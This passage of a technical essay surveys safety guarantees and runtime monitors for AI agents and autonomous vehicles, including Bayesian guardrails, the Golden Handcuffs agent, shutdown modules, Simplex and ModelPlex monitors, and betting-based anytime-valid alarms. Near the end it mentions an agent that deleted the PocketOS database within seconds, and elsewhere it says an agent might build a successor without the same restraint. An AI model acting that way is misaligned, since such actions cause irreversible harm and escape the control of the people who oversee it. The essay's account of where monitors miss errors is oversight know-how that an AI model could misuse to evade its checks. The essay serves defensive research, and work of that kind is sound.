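The proof uses the fact that failures lose points. If each unapproved action loses the machine at least 10 points, and its errors can lower its average score by no more than 0.05 points, it can act without approval at most 0.5% of the time. With margins of 10, 5 and 1, C is 1.3. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of any failure is at most 6.5%. If ε_model is 0.25, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the errors would also grow tenfold.

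The hardest premise to check is the limit on ε_model. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which engineers can estimate from a test set, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation. The average error can be low even when the error in a rare case is large, as in Suwandi's examples.

The machine's beliefs still matter, because it scores the off switch and irreversible effects by its own estimate of what will happen. If it wrongly believes that it can restore a deleted volume, the deletion may not lower its fourth score. It would still have to ask first, but the person might approve the deletion because of the same false belief. To show that the person benefits overall, Nayebi assumes that she switches the machine off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than stopping, a standard that Anthropic's testers did not come close to meeting.

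Nayebi extends the bound to tasks with several rounds, but only for very short-sighted machines. Let γ be the weight a machine gives the next round relative to the present one. Each of the three margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the scores could reach in one round. That total includes the heavy weight on waiting, while the margin for irreversible effects cannot exceed its own, much smaller weight. The conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, whereas a machine that plans ahead would have a γ close to 1. Nayebi notes in an appendix that raising the weight on waiting cannot satisfy its condition once γ reaches ½, and suggests capping rewards.

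The bound also weakens quickly with more rounds. When γ = 0.05, it contains a factor of 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent designed to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar situations. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds in which the reward drops to −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar situations to stay good and new ones to risk a large loss. Whenever it predicts a value of −1 or less for its own best plan, a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program, chooses the next action.

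If the agent gives probability q to a permanent drop to −L, its predicted value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L + 1)q

The mentor therefore takes over if q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough.

New events raise q because the prior covers every computable world, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. Some of these worlds behave exactly as the agent has observed until a certain event E first happens, and then give −L forever. Past experience is no evidence against them, because E has not happened yet. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own plan will never trigger E before a mentor does, provided that

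L ≥ 2^(K(E) + c)

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E from the agent's history, and c is a fixed constant. If one event takes 20 more bits to describe than another, guarding against it requires an L about a million times as large.

Unlike the Bayesian guardrail's bound, this result does not depend on the true world's prior probability, w. The proof requires only a prior that covers every computable world. However, w does affect how useful the agent is. On average, the agent yields out of caution on at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 7 million steps.

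The agent also lets mentors take over at random times so that it can learn from them. The chance of starting such a session is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time.

The safety result holds only if the mentors never cause the harmful event themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. The event must also be recognisable from the agent's history, so the result does not cover harm that leaves no trace there. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and might never achieve anything new that its mentors cannot. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

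No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior ranges over all computable worlds. An engineer would have to replace the prior with a trained approximation. The mentor takes over only when the agent's prediction is low enough, so if the approximation is too optimistic about a new situation, the mentor may never get control.

### Stopping the machine whatever it believes

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that detects a stop command and overrides the machine's planned action. Its code would be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The module should work even if the programmers have made large mistakes in the rewards, the prior or the list of actions. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

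The module would replace an assumption about everything the machine believes with a few assumptions that engineers can test. Engineers can send a stop command during a harmless task and measure how long the machine takes to stop. They can also work out beforehand what happens if it stops halfway through a job.

Someone also has to notice the problem in time. A stop button would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted within seconds.

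## Verified vehicles that monitor the assumptions of their proofs

Carey's shutdown module depends on a person noticing the danger in time. Some aircraft and vehicles carry a program that detects danger and takes over by itself. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from May 2016. A student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

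### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. An advanced controller drives or flies the vehicle. It may be a neural network or a person, and it does not need to be verified. A simpler, verified safety controller performs less well but can keep the vehicle safe. A monitor switches control to the safety controller whenever the advanced controller's next command might make recovery impossible.

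In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items in a list, not to add, change or delete them, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct, however faulty the fast program is.

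Steering commands are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether one is correct. The monitor can only check that the vehicle can still be recovered afterwards. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight software and a second controller based on the older 747's. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older design can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this arrangement for vehicles with learned controllers.

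### When to take over

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, in which the safety controller can prevent any future breach. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can no longer stop. The monitor has to act while the state is still recoverable.

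Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its safety controller brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v with braking b is v²/(2b), or 40 m. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check, the car might travel another 2 m and then need 40.8 m to stop, so the monitor must take over when the gap falls below about 42.8 m.

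This guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, but it depends on an assumption about the brakes. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 80 m, so a car that starts braking 42.8 m from the wall hits it at about 49 km/h. The monitor and safety controller must also run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either of them breaks the guarantee.

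Engineers could assume weak brakes and take over earlier, but needless takeovers also cause problems. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. To choose a threshold, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they must. They then set the standard that the system should act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

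Auto GCAS also monitors some of its own assumptions. It does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

### Conditions derived from a proof

An engineer can work out the braking condition by hand. For more complicated systems, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives the conditions to monitor from the safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) demonstrates the method on a bouncing ball.

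The engineer writes a model α, a program that combines sudden changes, such as control decisions or bounces, with differential equations for motion. She then proves a statement of the form

P → [α]Q

This means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of α. For the ball, P includes the premises that it starts at rest at height H and that every bounce returns it at full speed. Q is the claim that the ball never goes below the floor or above H. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

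While the real system runs, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the latest readings. If x is the previous state and x⁺ the new one, the condition is

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

which means that at least one run of α leads from the old state to the new one. ModelPlex turns this into ordinary arithmetic in advance, so the onboard computer does not have to solve differential equations. If the system was in a state covered by the proof and the condition is true, its new state is covered too. For the ball, the main part of the arithmetic is

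2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

Here x is now the height, v is the velocity and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The equation requires any gain in height to match the loss of speed.

A real ball fails this test. A ball dropped from 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s and might bounce back at 80% of that speed. Its height is the same just before and just after the bounce, so the left side is zero, but the right side is about 7. The monitor raises an alarm because the premise about bounces is false. Yet the ball rises only 64 cm, so the claim that it never exceeds its starting height is still true. The weaker premise that a ball never bounces back faster than it landed would have supported the same claim without causing this alarm. Engineers who plan to monitor a proof therefore have reason to look for the weakest premises that still support it.

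What a vehicle can do after an alarm depends on what went wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish bad commands from unexpected physical behaviour. A monitor can replace a bad command before it reaches the motors, and they prove that a suitable fallback then preserves safety. Their recovery theorem for unexpected physical behaviour assumes that the fallback acts from the start of the deviation, which no vehicle can do because the monitor detects the deviation only after it has begun.

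### A probability for each premise

ModelPlex monitors give a yes or no answer, but a probability is more informative when evidence about a premise is noisy or builds up slowly. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for estimating the probability that each premise is true and combining the estimates into one figure for the whole guarantee. The method is designed for vehicles with neural-network controllers, which take too long to re-verify while the vehicle is moving.

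They first verify the vehicle under stated assumptions. They divide the possible starting states and model settings into small boxes and run the verifier on each. The guarantee holds under the conditions covered by the boxes that pass. They then write these conditions as a logical formula whose parts can each have a monitor. For two assumptions, A₁ and A₂, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂ if both are necessary, or A₁ ∨ A₂ if either is enough, as with two redundant sensors.

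Next they build a monitor for each premise and calibrate it. If a monitor's raw output is m, they replace it with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

and choose c and d to fit recorded cases in which they know whether the premise was true. This standard correction is called Platt scaling.

Measures of a monitor's quality include calibration error and overconfidence error. Calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's stated confidence and how often the premise is true. Overconfidence error is the largest amount by which confidence exceeds that frequency at any confidence level. Suppose a monitor outputs 80% half the time and 30% the other half. If the premise is true in 70% of the first group of cases and 35% of the second, the calibration error is 0.075 and the overconfidence error is 0.10.

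The last step is to combine the monitors. If both assumptions are necessary, the simplest rule is to multiply their probabilities, so two monitors that each give 90% combine to 81%.

### Premises that fail together

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct if the premises are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other is true. The table shows how much independence matters when each premise is true 90% of the time.

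| How the premises fail | Both are true | At least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |
| Never together | 80% | 100% |

If a proof needs both of its premises and they share a cause of failure, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold. A vehicle that relies on this product is then more cautious than it needs to be. If either premise is enough, a shared cause is dangerous. When each premise has a 10% chance of failing and they always fail together, the chance that both fail is 10%, instead of the 1% calculated by assuming independence. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the premises share a cause of failure. Their exception is correct when either premise is enough, but when both are necessary, a shared cause makes the assumption more conservative.

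The product overstates the chance that all the premises are true when their failures tend to occur at different times. With two premises, the error in this example is only one percentage point. With ten premises that are each true 90% of the time, the product is 35%. But if no two of them ever fail together, all ten are never true at once.

Redundant parts often share causes of failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists shared software, communication, calibration and power. To prevent shared failures, certification standards forbid a vehicle's verified safety layer from using information produced by machine learning. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose an exception based on a map of which components depend on which. Their safety layer backs up a learned obstacle detector and can use the output of a learned lane detector, because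 neither detector depends on the other's output. But both detectors may use the same sensors, so a dirty sensor could still affect both.

The product rule of Ruchkin and colleagues needs less than full independence. It is enough if the premises are independent among cases with the same combined confidence. If heavy rain lowers both monitors' outputs, for example, the combined figure already reflects the rain. The condition was approximately true in their experiments. Under this and some related conditions, and if a and b are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors at any output, the product's average calibration error is at most

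√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + a + b + ab

as long as a and b are small. Var M₁ and Var M₂ measure how much the monitors' outputs vary. With a and b at 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14.

### From true premises to safe vehicles

The combined monitor estimates whether the proof applies, but the people in the vehicle want to know whether they are safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, as an estimate of safety, the monitor has a calibration error of at most

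e₁ + e₂ + e₃

- e₁ is the highest chance that the vehicle is safe when its behaviour is outside what the model can produce.
- e₂ is the highest chance that it is safe when its behaviour fits the model but the premises are false.
- e₃ is the combined monitor's calibration error as an estimate of whether the premises are true.

With values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the error is at most 0.17. The bound gets worse when the vehicle is safer, because a vehicle may be safe even when the proof does not apply, and the monitor's confidence is then too low.

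Overconfidence has a simpler bound. If the monitor never overstates the probability of the premises by more than e, it never overstates the probability of safety by more than e, because true premises guarantee safety and safety is therefore at least as probable as the premises. An engineer who only wants to avoid false reassurance doesn't need to know e₁ or e₂.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

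Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain speed for the other. They ran it 2,002 times and counted a run as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The proof assumed that the car's starting position and sensor errors were within the verified range, and that the car moved as expected on the gentler of two possible hills. The simulator chose the hill at random, so the second assumption was often false.

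The underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and inspected it for cracks. It counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, so that its sonar could still scan the pipe. The premises of the safety proof were that the vehicle's position and heading were in the verified range and that it turned as the model predicted. In each of the 194 runs, there was a 33% chance that a fin would get stuck and limit the vehicle's turns.

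The table gives errors in predicting safety. The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. The researchers fitted the logistic regression, a statistical model, to joint records of both monitors and the premises.

| Method | Car: calibration error | Car: overconfidence | Underwater: calibration error | Underwater: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state or position monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
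| Motion monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

In the car study, the product had little more than half the calibration error of the better single monitor. The starting-state monitor was very accurate about its own premise (calibration error 0.021), but it predicted safety poorly because it did not account for the hill. The product was also better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, giving a randomly chosen safe run a higher score than an unsafe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the better single monitor.

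The underwater study is less convincing. The product's calibration error of 0.107 barely differs from the position monitor's 0.111, and both figures varied by 0.03 or more when the researchers divided the data differently. Overconfidence fell more, from 0.316 to 0.184, but those figures varied by about 0.12.

An overconfidence error of 0.18 is serious for a vehicle that must decide whether to continue. If the monitor outputs 95% and the true figure is 77%, the chance of failure is 23% instead of 5%. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. In the underwater study, the product was no longer overconfident, but its calibration error rose to 0.31. In the car study, its overconfidence stayed at 0.18. The car's motion monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more, when a vehicle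 would be most likely to continue. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warnings rather than final decisions.

Logistic regression was less overconfident, particularly for the car. But it needs data from both monitors running together, whereas separate teams can build and calibrate monitors for the product rule.

The experiments also measured the chance of harm if the safety argument fails, which was the hardest number to find for the Large Hadron Collider. When the premises were false, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time, so their chances of failure were 82% and 94%. Researchers can measure this in a simulator because failures there do no harm. The figures apply only to these demanding test conditions. For example, the underwater vehicle always started out heading towards the pipe and had to turn sharply.

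### How often the premises held in Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies a hand-built version of ModelPlex to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system that developers use on real roads. The study covers the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The path is a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed.

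Autoware's control rules were too complicated for the proof, so Ishii used a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved that a vehicle obeying the model always stays within a margin ε of an arc leading to its waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. Ishii also proved that some sequence of accelerations will take a moving vehicle to a waypoint ahead of it.

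The monitored premises were that the vehicle started in a permitted state, that its steering arc passed close enough to the waypoint, and that its acceleration stayed within 1.5 m/s² either way and left enough distance to reach the target speed. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a basic simulator and a more detailed one called AWSIM. A script then checked the recordings in segments, each running from one vehicle position to the waypoint it was heading for. With ε at 0.2 m and a speed margin of 0.8 m/s, the results were:

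| Segment | Basic simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state not permitted | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All premises true, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All premises true, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| Later premise false, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Later premise false, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The premises therefore held in 84% of segments in the basic simulator and 77% in AWSIM. When a premise failed after a permitted start, the vehicle missed its waypoint 84% of the time in the basic simulator and 90% in AWSIM. A miss means the vehicle was outside the margins for position or speed, which is not necessarily dangerous. Setting ε to 5 cm made the claim more precise, but all the premises then held in only 64% of segments in the basic simulator and 44% in AWSIM.

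In the experiments, no vehicle missed its waypoint while all the premises were true. The proof does not guarantee this, because it shows that suitable accelerations exist but not that Autoware will choose them. The basic simulator alone provided more than 2,000 segments, although some overlap and so are not independent tests.

The percentages may overstate Autoware's performance, because planning or control failures left 7 tasks in the basic simulator and 19 in AWSIM without any recording to check. The monitor checked only recordings, so it never intervened, though Ishii reports that it is fast enough to run live. The proof does not cover collisions, so a vehicle could satisfy every monitored premise while accurately following a path into an obstacle.

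*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows what can happen when a monitor covers only some of what people care about. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the car completed 73%.

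### Premises that no sensor can observe

Many premises concern quantities that sensors measure imprecisely. Mitsch and Platzer require the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true value compatible with a reading. The monitor then checks that the model and at least one such value can explain the sensor readings.

Suppose an aircraft's safety proof assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed, and the sensor measuring that speed is accurate to within 0.1 units. The sensor reads 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 in turn. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts them all, because two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that combines all the readings detects the change. The first reading limits the true speed to between 0.35 and 0.55, and the third to between 0.55 and 0.75, so a constant speed would have to be exactly 0.55. The fourth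 reading requires a speed of at least 0.65, so the speed cannot have been constant. Mitsch and Platzer prove that such a monitor can detect gradual drift while storing only the current limits instead of every reading.

This still relies on the assumption that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1. If the sensor always reads 0.3 too low and the vehicle measures nothing else that depends on the speed, the readings look consistent. Comparing different kinds of sensors can expose the fault, unless the same cause affects the other sensors too. Tests that compare a whole model's predictions with the sensor readings have the same limitation, because they rely on the same readings.

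Calibrating a monitor for a hidden premise is also difficult, because Platt scaling needs past cases in which someone knows whether the premise was true. Ruchkin and colleagues had this information because they controlled the simulations, but an engineer with a real underwater vehicle may never find out exactly where it was. She can calibrate the monitor in a simulator, but the accuracy of its confidence then depends on how realistic the simulator is. She could instead compare the monitor's confidence with how often real trips ended safely, but she would need enough failed trips to estimate that rate.

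A vehicle can sometimes weaken the assumption its proof needs by changing how it drives. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, a laser scanner is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the equipment. The vehicle cannot rule out lower obstacles, because it might not detect them. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m. A car that needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s is guaranteed to detect an obstacle in time only if the obstacle is at least 90 cm high. At 10 m/s it needs 10 m to stop, so the minimum height falls to 30 cm and the car no longer has to assume that there are no obstacles between 30 and 90 cm high.

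The same approach can help when a proof depends on other people's intentions. Mitsch and Platzer's flight example assumes that the other aircraft will keep flying straight. A monitor can confirm that the aircraft has flown straight so far, but not that its pilot will continue. A designer could instead assume a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can turn, and keep far enough away to allow for any turn within that limit. This requires more space, but an engineer can check the limit against the aircraft's specifications before the flight.

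## A statistical alarm for a world model that no longer fits

A single bounce of a ball can show that a model of the ball is wrong, if the bounce is impossible under the model. But many world models give only probabilities, so almost any single observation is possible. If a model gives a robot's moves a 75% chance of success, one failed move doesn't show that the model is wrong, and three in a row are only mildly surprising. A monitor for such a model has to add up evidence over many steps and decide when there is enough to raise an alarm. The monitors on verified vehicles check individual premises of a proof. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes a monitor that tests a whole probabilistic model and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

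### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A conventional test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a correct model 5% of the time if the statistician fixes the sample size in advance and tests only once. A monitor tests after every step, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's finding that ten checks of accumulating data raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Testing at 1.07% each time brings the total back to 5%, but only for ten planned checks.

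The problem gets worse with more checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey in which people choose at random, so there is no effect to find. A researcher who tested after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, would find a false effect in about 35% of such surveys. In a simulation with up to 100 million respondents, the figure was above 90%.

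An agent may run for months with no fixed end, so it needs a limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A monitor is anytime-valid at level α if its chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α when the model is right.

### Betting against the model

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain how to get such a limit by treating the test as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a payoff e(x) for every possible outcome x, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome that occurred. Each bet must be fair, which means that

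Σ p(x) e(x) ≤ 1 for every p in U

Here U is the model's uncertainty set, as in robust control. Kurečka and colleagues use a set because a model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, and a monitor that tested one exact model would eventually raise an alarm because of that small error alone.

If the real probabilities stay inside U, no bets can increase the monitor's wealth on average. If they lie outside U, some bets do, and a monitor that keeps finding them can grow its wealth without limit. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

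The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which also supports the Bayesian guardrail. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a theorem that the average wealth in a fair game is at most 1 when play stops, whatever the stopping rule. If a monitor with a correct model stopped when its wealth reached 20, and this happened in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would push the average above 1.

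This guarantee holds even if the environment's real probabilities change at every step, as long as they remain in the set. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, when the set is defined by limits on the probabilities, for every valid monitor there is a betting monitor that never raises its first alarm later. The guarantee has no time limit, but *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary for a run of limited length.

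### A robot in the wind

The main example is an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%, both outside that range.

Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor always sets a payoff of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The model's most favourable case for this bet is a success rate of 0.85, where the average payoff is

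0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

The bet is therefore fair. Because wealth multiplies from step to step, its logarithm adds, and the average logarithm of the payoff shows how fast wealth grows in the long run. In the wind this is

0.95 log 1.1 + 0.05 log 0.4 ≈ 0.045

Wealth typically grows by about 4.5% a step and reaches 20 after about log 20 / 0.045, or 67 steps. An unbroken run of 32 successes would also reach 20, but each slip cancels nearly ten successes. If the real success rate were 85%, wealth would typically shrink by about 5% a step. Making the limit on false alarms 50 times stricter, from α = 0.05 to α = 0.001, little more than doubles the time to an alarm, to about 154 steps.

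A high average payoff isn't enough to make a bet useful. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and in the wind its average payoff is about 1.12. But the first slip reduces the monitor's wealth to zero for good, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed. The chance of that is 38% in the wind and 4.6% at a success rate of 85%, just within the permitted 5%.

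Small errors take much longer to detect. If moves to the right really succeeded 88% of the time, the original bet would lose money, because it gains only when the rate is above about 91%. Even the best fair bet would need about 800 steps. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, prove that some delay of this kind is unavoidable. For any valid test that is sure to detect the mismatch eventually, the average number of steps is at least roughly

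log(1/α) / D

where D is the relative entropy between the real probabilities and the nearest ones the model permits. For a success rate of 88%, D is only 0.0037.

### What the monitor needs to observe

A real monitor starts without information about the wind, so it has to learn which bets gain. How quickly it learns depends on its features, which are the information about each step that its betting rule can use. Kurečka and colleagues compared several choices of features on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose to move left 90% of the time.

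| Features | Steps to alarm with the best fixed bet | Steps to alarm while learning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position before and after the move | 175 | 350 |
| How probable the model had made the outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| The exact cell, direction and outcome | Not reported | 2,100 |

A reference monitor given the real probabilities took about 130 steps. The monitor in the last row (similar to earlier ones by Sethi and colleagues, among others) is slow because it learns about the wind separately in every cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The monitor in the middle row follows *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) and scores each prediction against what happened. It pools the evidence from all cells but ignores where the agent went.

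The monitor designed by Kurečka and colleagues learns by dividing its wealth equally among 300 betting rules with random settings and letting each share grow or shrink. The rules that suit the real environment soon hold most of the wealth. If one rule multiplies its share by 6,000, that share alone is worth 20, which is enough to trigger the alarm. The monitor's wealth is therefore at most 300 times smaller than if it had known the best rule in advance and bet everything on it. Making up a factor of 300 takes about 130 extra steps at the growth rate in the 67-step example.

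A monitor can miss an error completely if its features are poorly chosen. Suppose the agent moves left and right equally often, and its moves succeed 95% of the time to the right and 55% of the time to the left. The average is 75%, the middle of the model's range. A monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities cannot detect the wind, however long it runs, because outcomes predicted at 75% do happen 75% of the time. The monitor that uses positions can detect it because the agent keeps ending up further to the right than the model allows.

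A monitor that bets on positions can also miss errors. If the wind blew right on odd steps and left on even ones, a fixed bet on the right-hand cell would lose on the even steps what it gained on the odd ones. A designer who isn't sure which errors to expect can divide the wealth among monitors with different features. With ten monitors, an alarm is justified if any one reaches 200, and waiting for that would add about 51 steps in the 67-step example. The monitors can still miss errors that show up only in a feature nobody thought to include.

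### Results in 23 environments

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 cases in 23 simulated environments. Eighteen of the environments were standard test models, such as communication protocols, and five were grids or lines with wind. They altered the standard models' probabilities in nine ways, for example by swapping the most and least likely outcomes, and gave the monitors the altered versions. For the grids and lines, they gave the monitors a model without wind. They ran each case 300 times for 10,000 steps, with α set to 0.05.

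In 148 of the cases, the model was correct or its uncertainty set included the real probabilities. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148. The researchers measured detection on the 210,221 runs in which an "oracle" monitor that was given the real probabilities raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Mismatches missed | New monitor was earlier | New monitor was later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor, using predicted probabilities | 5.0% | | |
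| Scores of predictions | 15.8% | 35.3% | 11.6% |
| Separate estimates for each transition | 21.5% | 20.4% | 12.0% |

Most of the other runs were ties. The table makes all three monitors look a little better than they were, because it leaves out the runs in which even the oracle raised no alarm, roughly a tenth of all runs with a wrong model.

The new monitor in this comparison had no information about position, but on the grids and lines Kurečka and colleagues also tried a version that did. It detected nearly twice as many mismatches as the version without positions, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-based one. The score-based monitor missed 66% of these mismatches, so the version with positions must have caught nearly all of them. But its designers knew that the error was a wind in one direction, for which position is an ideal feature.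 The result therefore shows how much a good feature can help, but is weaker evidence of how often engineers would choose one for an error they have not foreseen.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In the slowest environment, where a state could have up to 125 successors, the new monitor took 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core.

### How much an alarm or a silence proves

With α = 0.05, a correct model has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm, but an alarm does not imply a 95% chance that the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the monitor would raise an alarm for 80% of wrong models and 5% of correct ones. By Bayes' law, an alarm increases the chance that the model is wrong to only about 14%.

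If stopping does little harm, a 14% chance that the model is wrong may be reason enough to stop. The agent can also keep monitoring while it waits. If the model is correct, the chance that the monitor's wealth ever reaches 400 is at most 0.25%. If the monitor would still detect 80% of wrong models at that threshold, reaching it would raise the chance that the model is wrong from 14% to about 76%. An agent should therefore report the monitor's wealth as well as whether the monitor has raised an alarm.

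The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but its strength depends on the monitor. In the same example, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that the model is wrong from 1% to about 0.2%. If the monitor detected only 34% of wrong models, as the score-based one did on the grids and lines, the chance would fall only to 0.7%.

Henzinger and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can judge only how well the model has predicted "thus far", so even a good monitor's lack of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the model will stay accurate. A simple betting monitor is also slow to detect a model that is right at first and wrong later. Suppose moves succeed 75% of the time for the first 100 steps, and then the wind starts. By then, the bet that pays 1.1 or 0.4 will typically have lost almost all its wealth, and it will need about 420 further steps to raise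 an alarm instead of 67.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this delay by keeping some wealth in reserve and regularly starting new bets with it. If the monitor starts a bet every ten steps and splits its wealth using the paper's suggested formula, the bet that starts at step 100 receives 0.5% of the original wealth and reaches the threshold about 185 steps later. *E-detectors* (2022) develops a general method for detecting such changes, with explicit limits on the worst-case average delay.

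### Alarms that come too late

A monitor needs to observe outcomes, and one of them may be the accident it is meant to prevent. If the wind gave the robot a 1% chance per step of falling off a ledge, the robot would have a 49% chance of falling within the 67 steps that the alarm typically takes. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single command, so an alarm that needs a series of outcomes could not have warned it. An agent therefore has to check its premises directly before an irreversible action.

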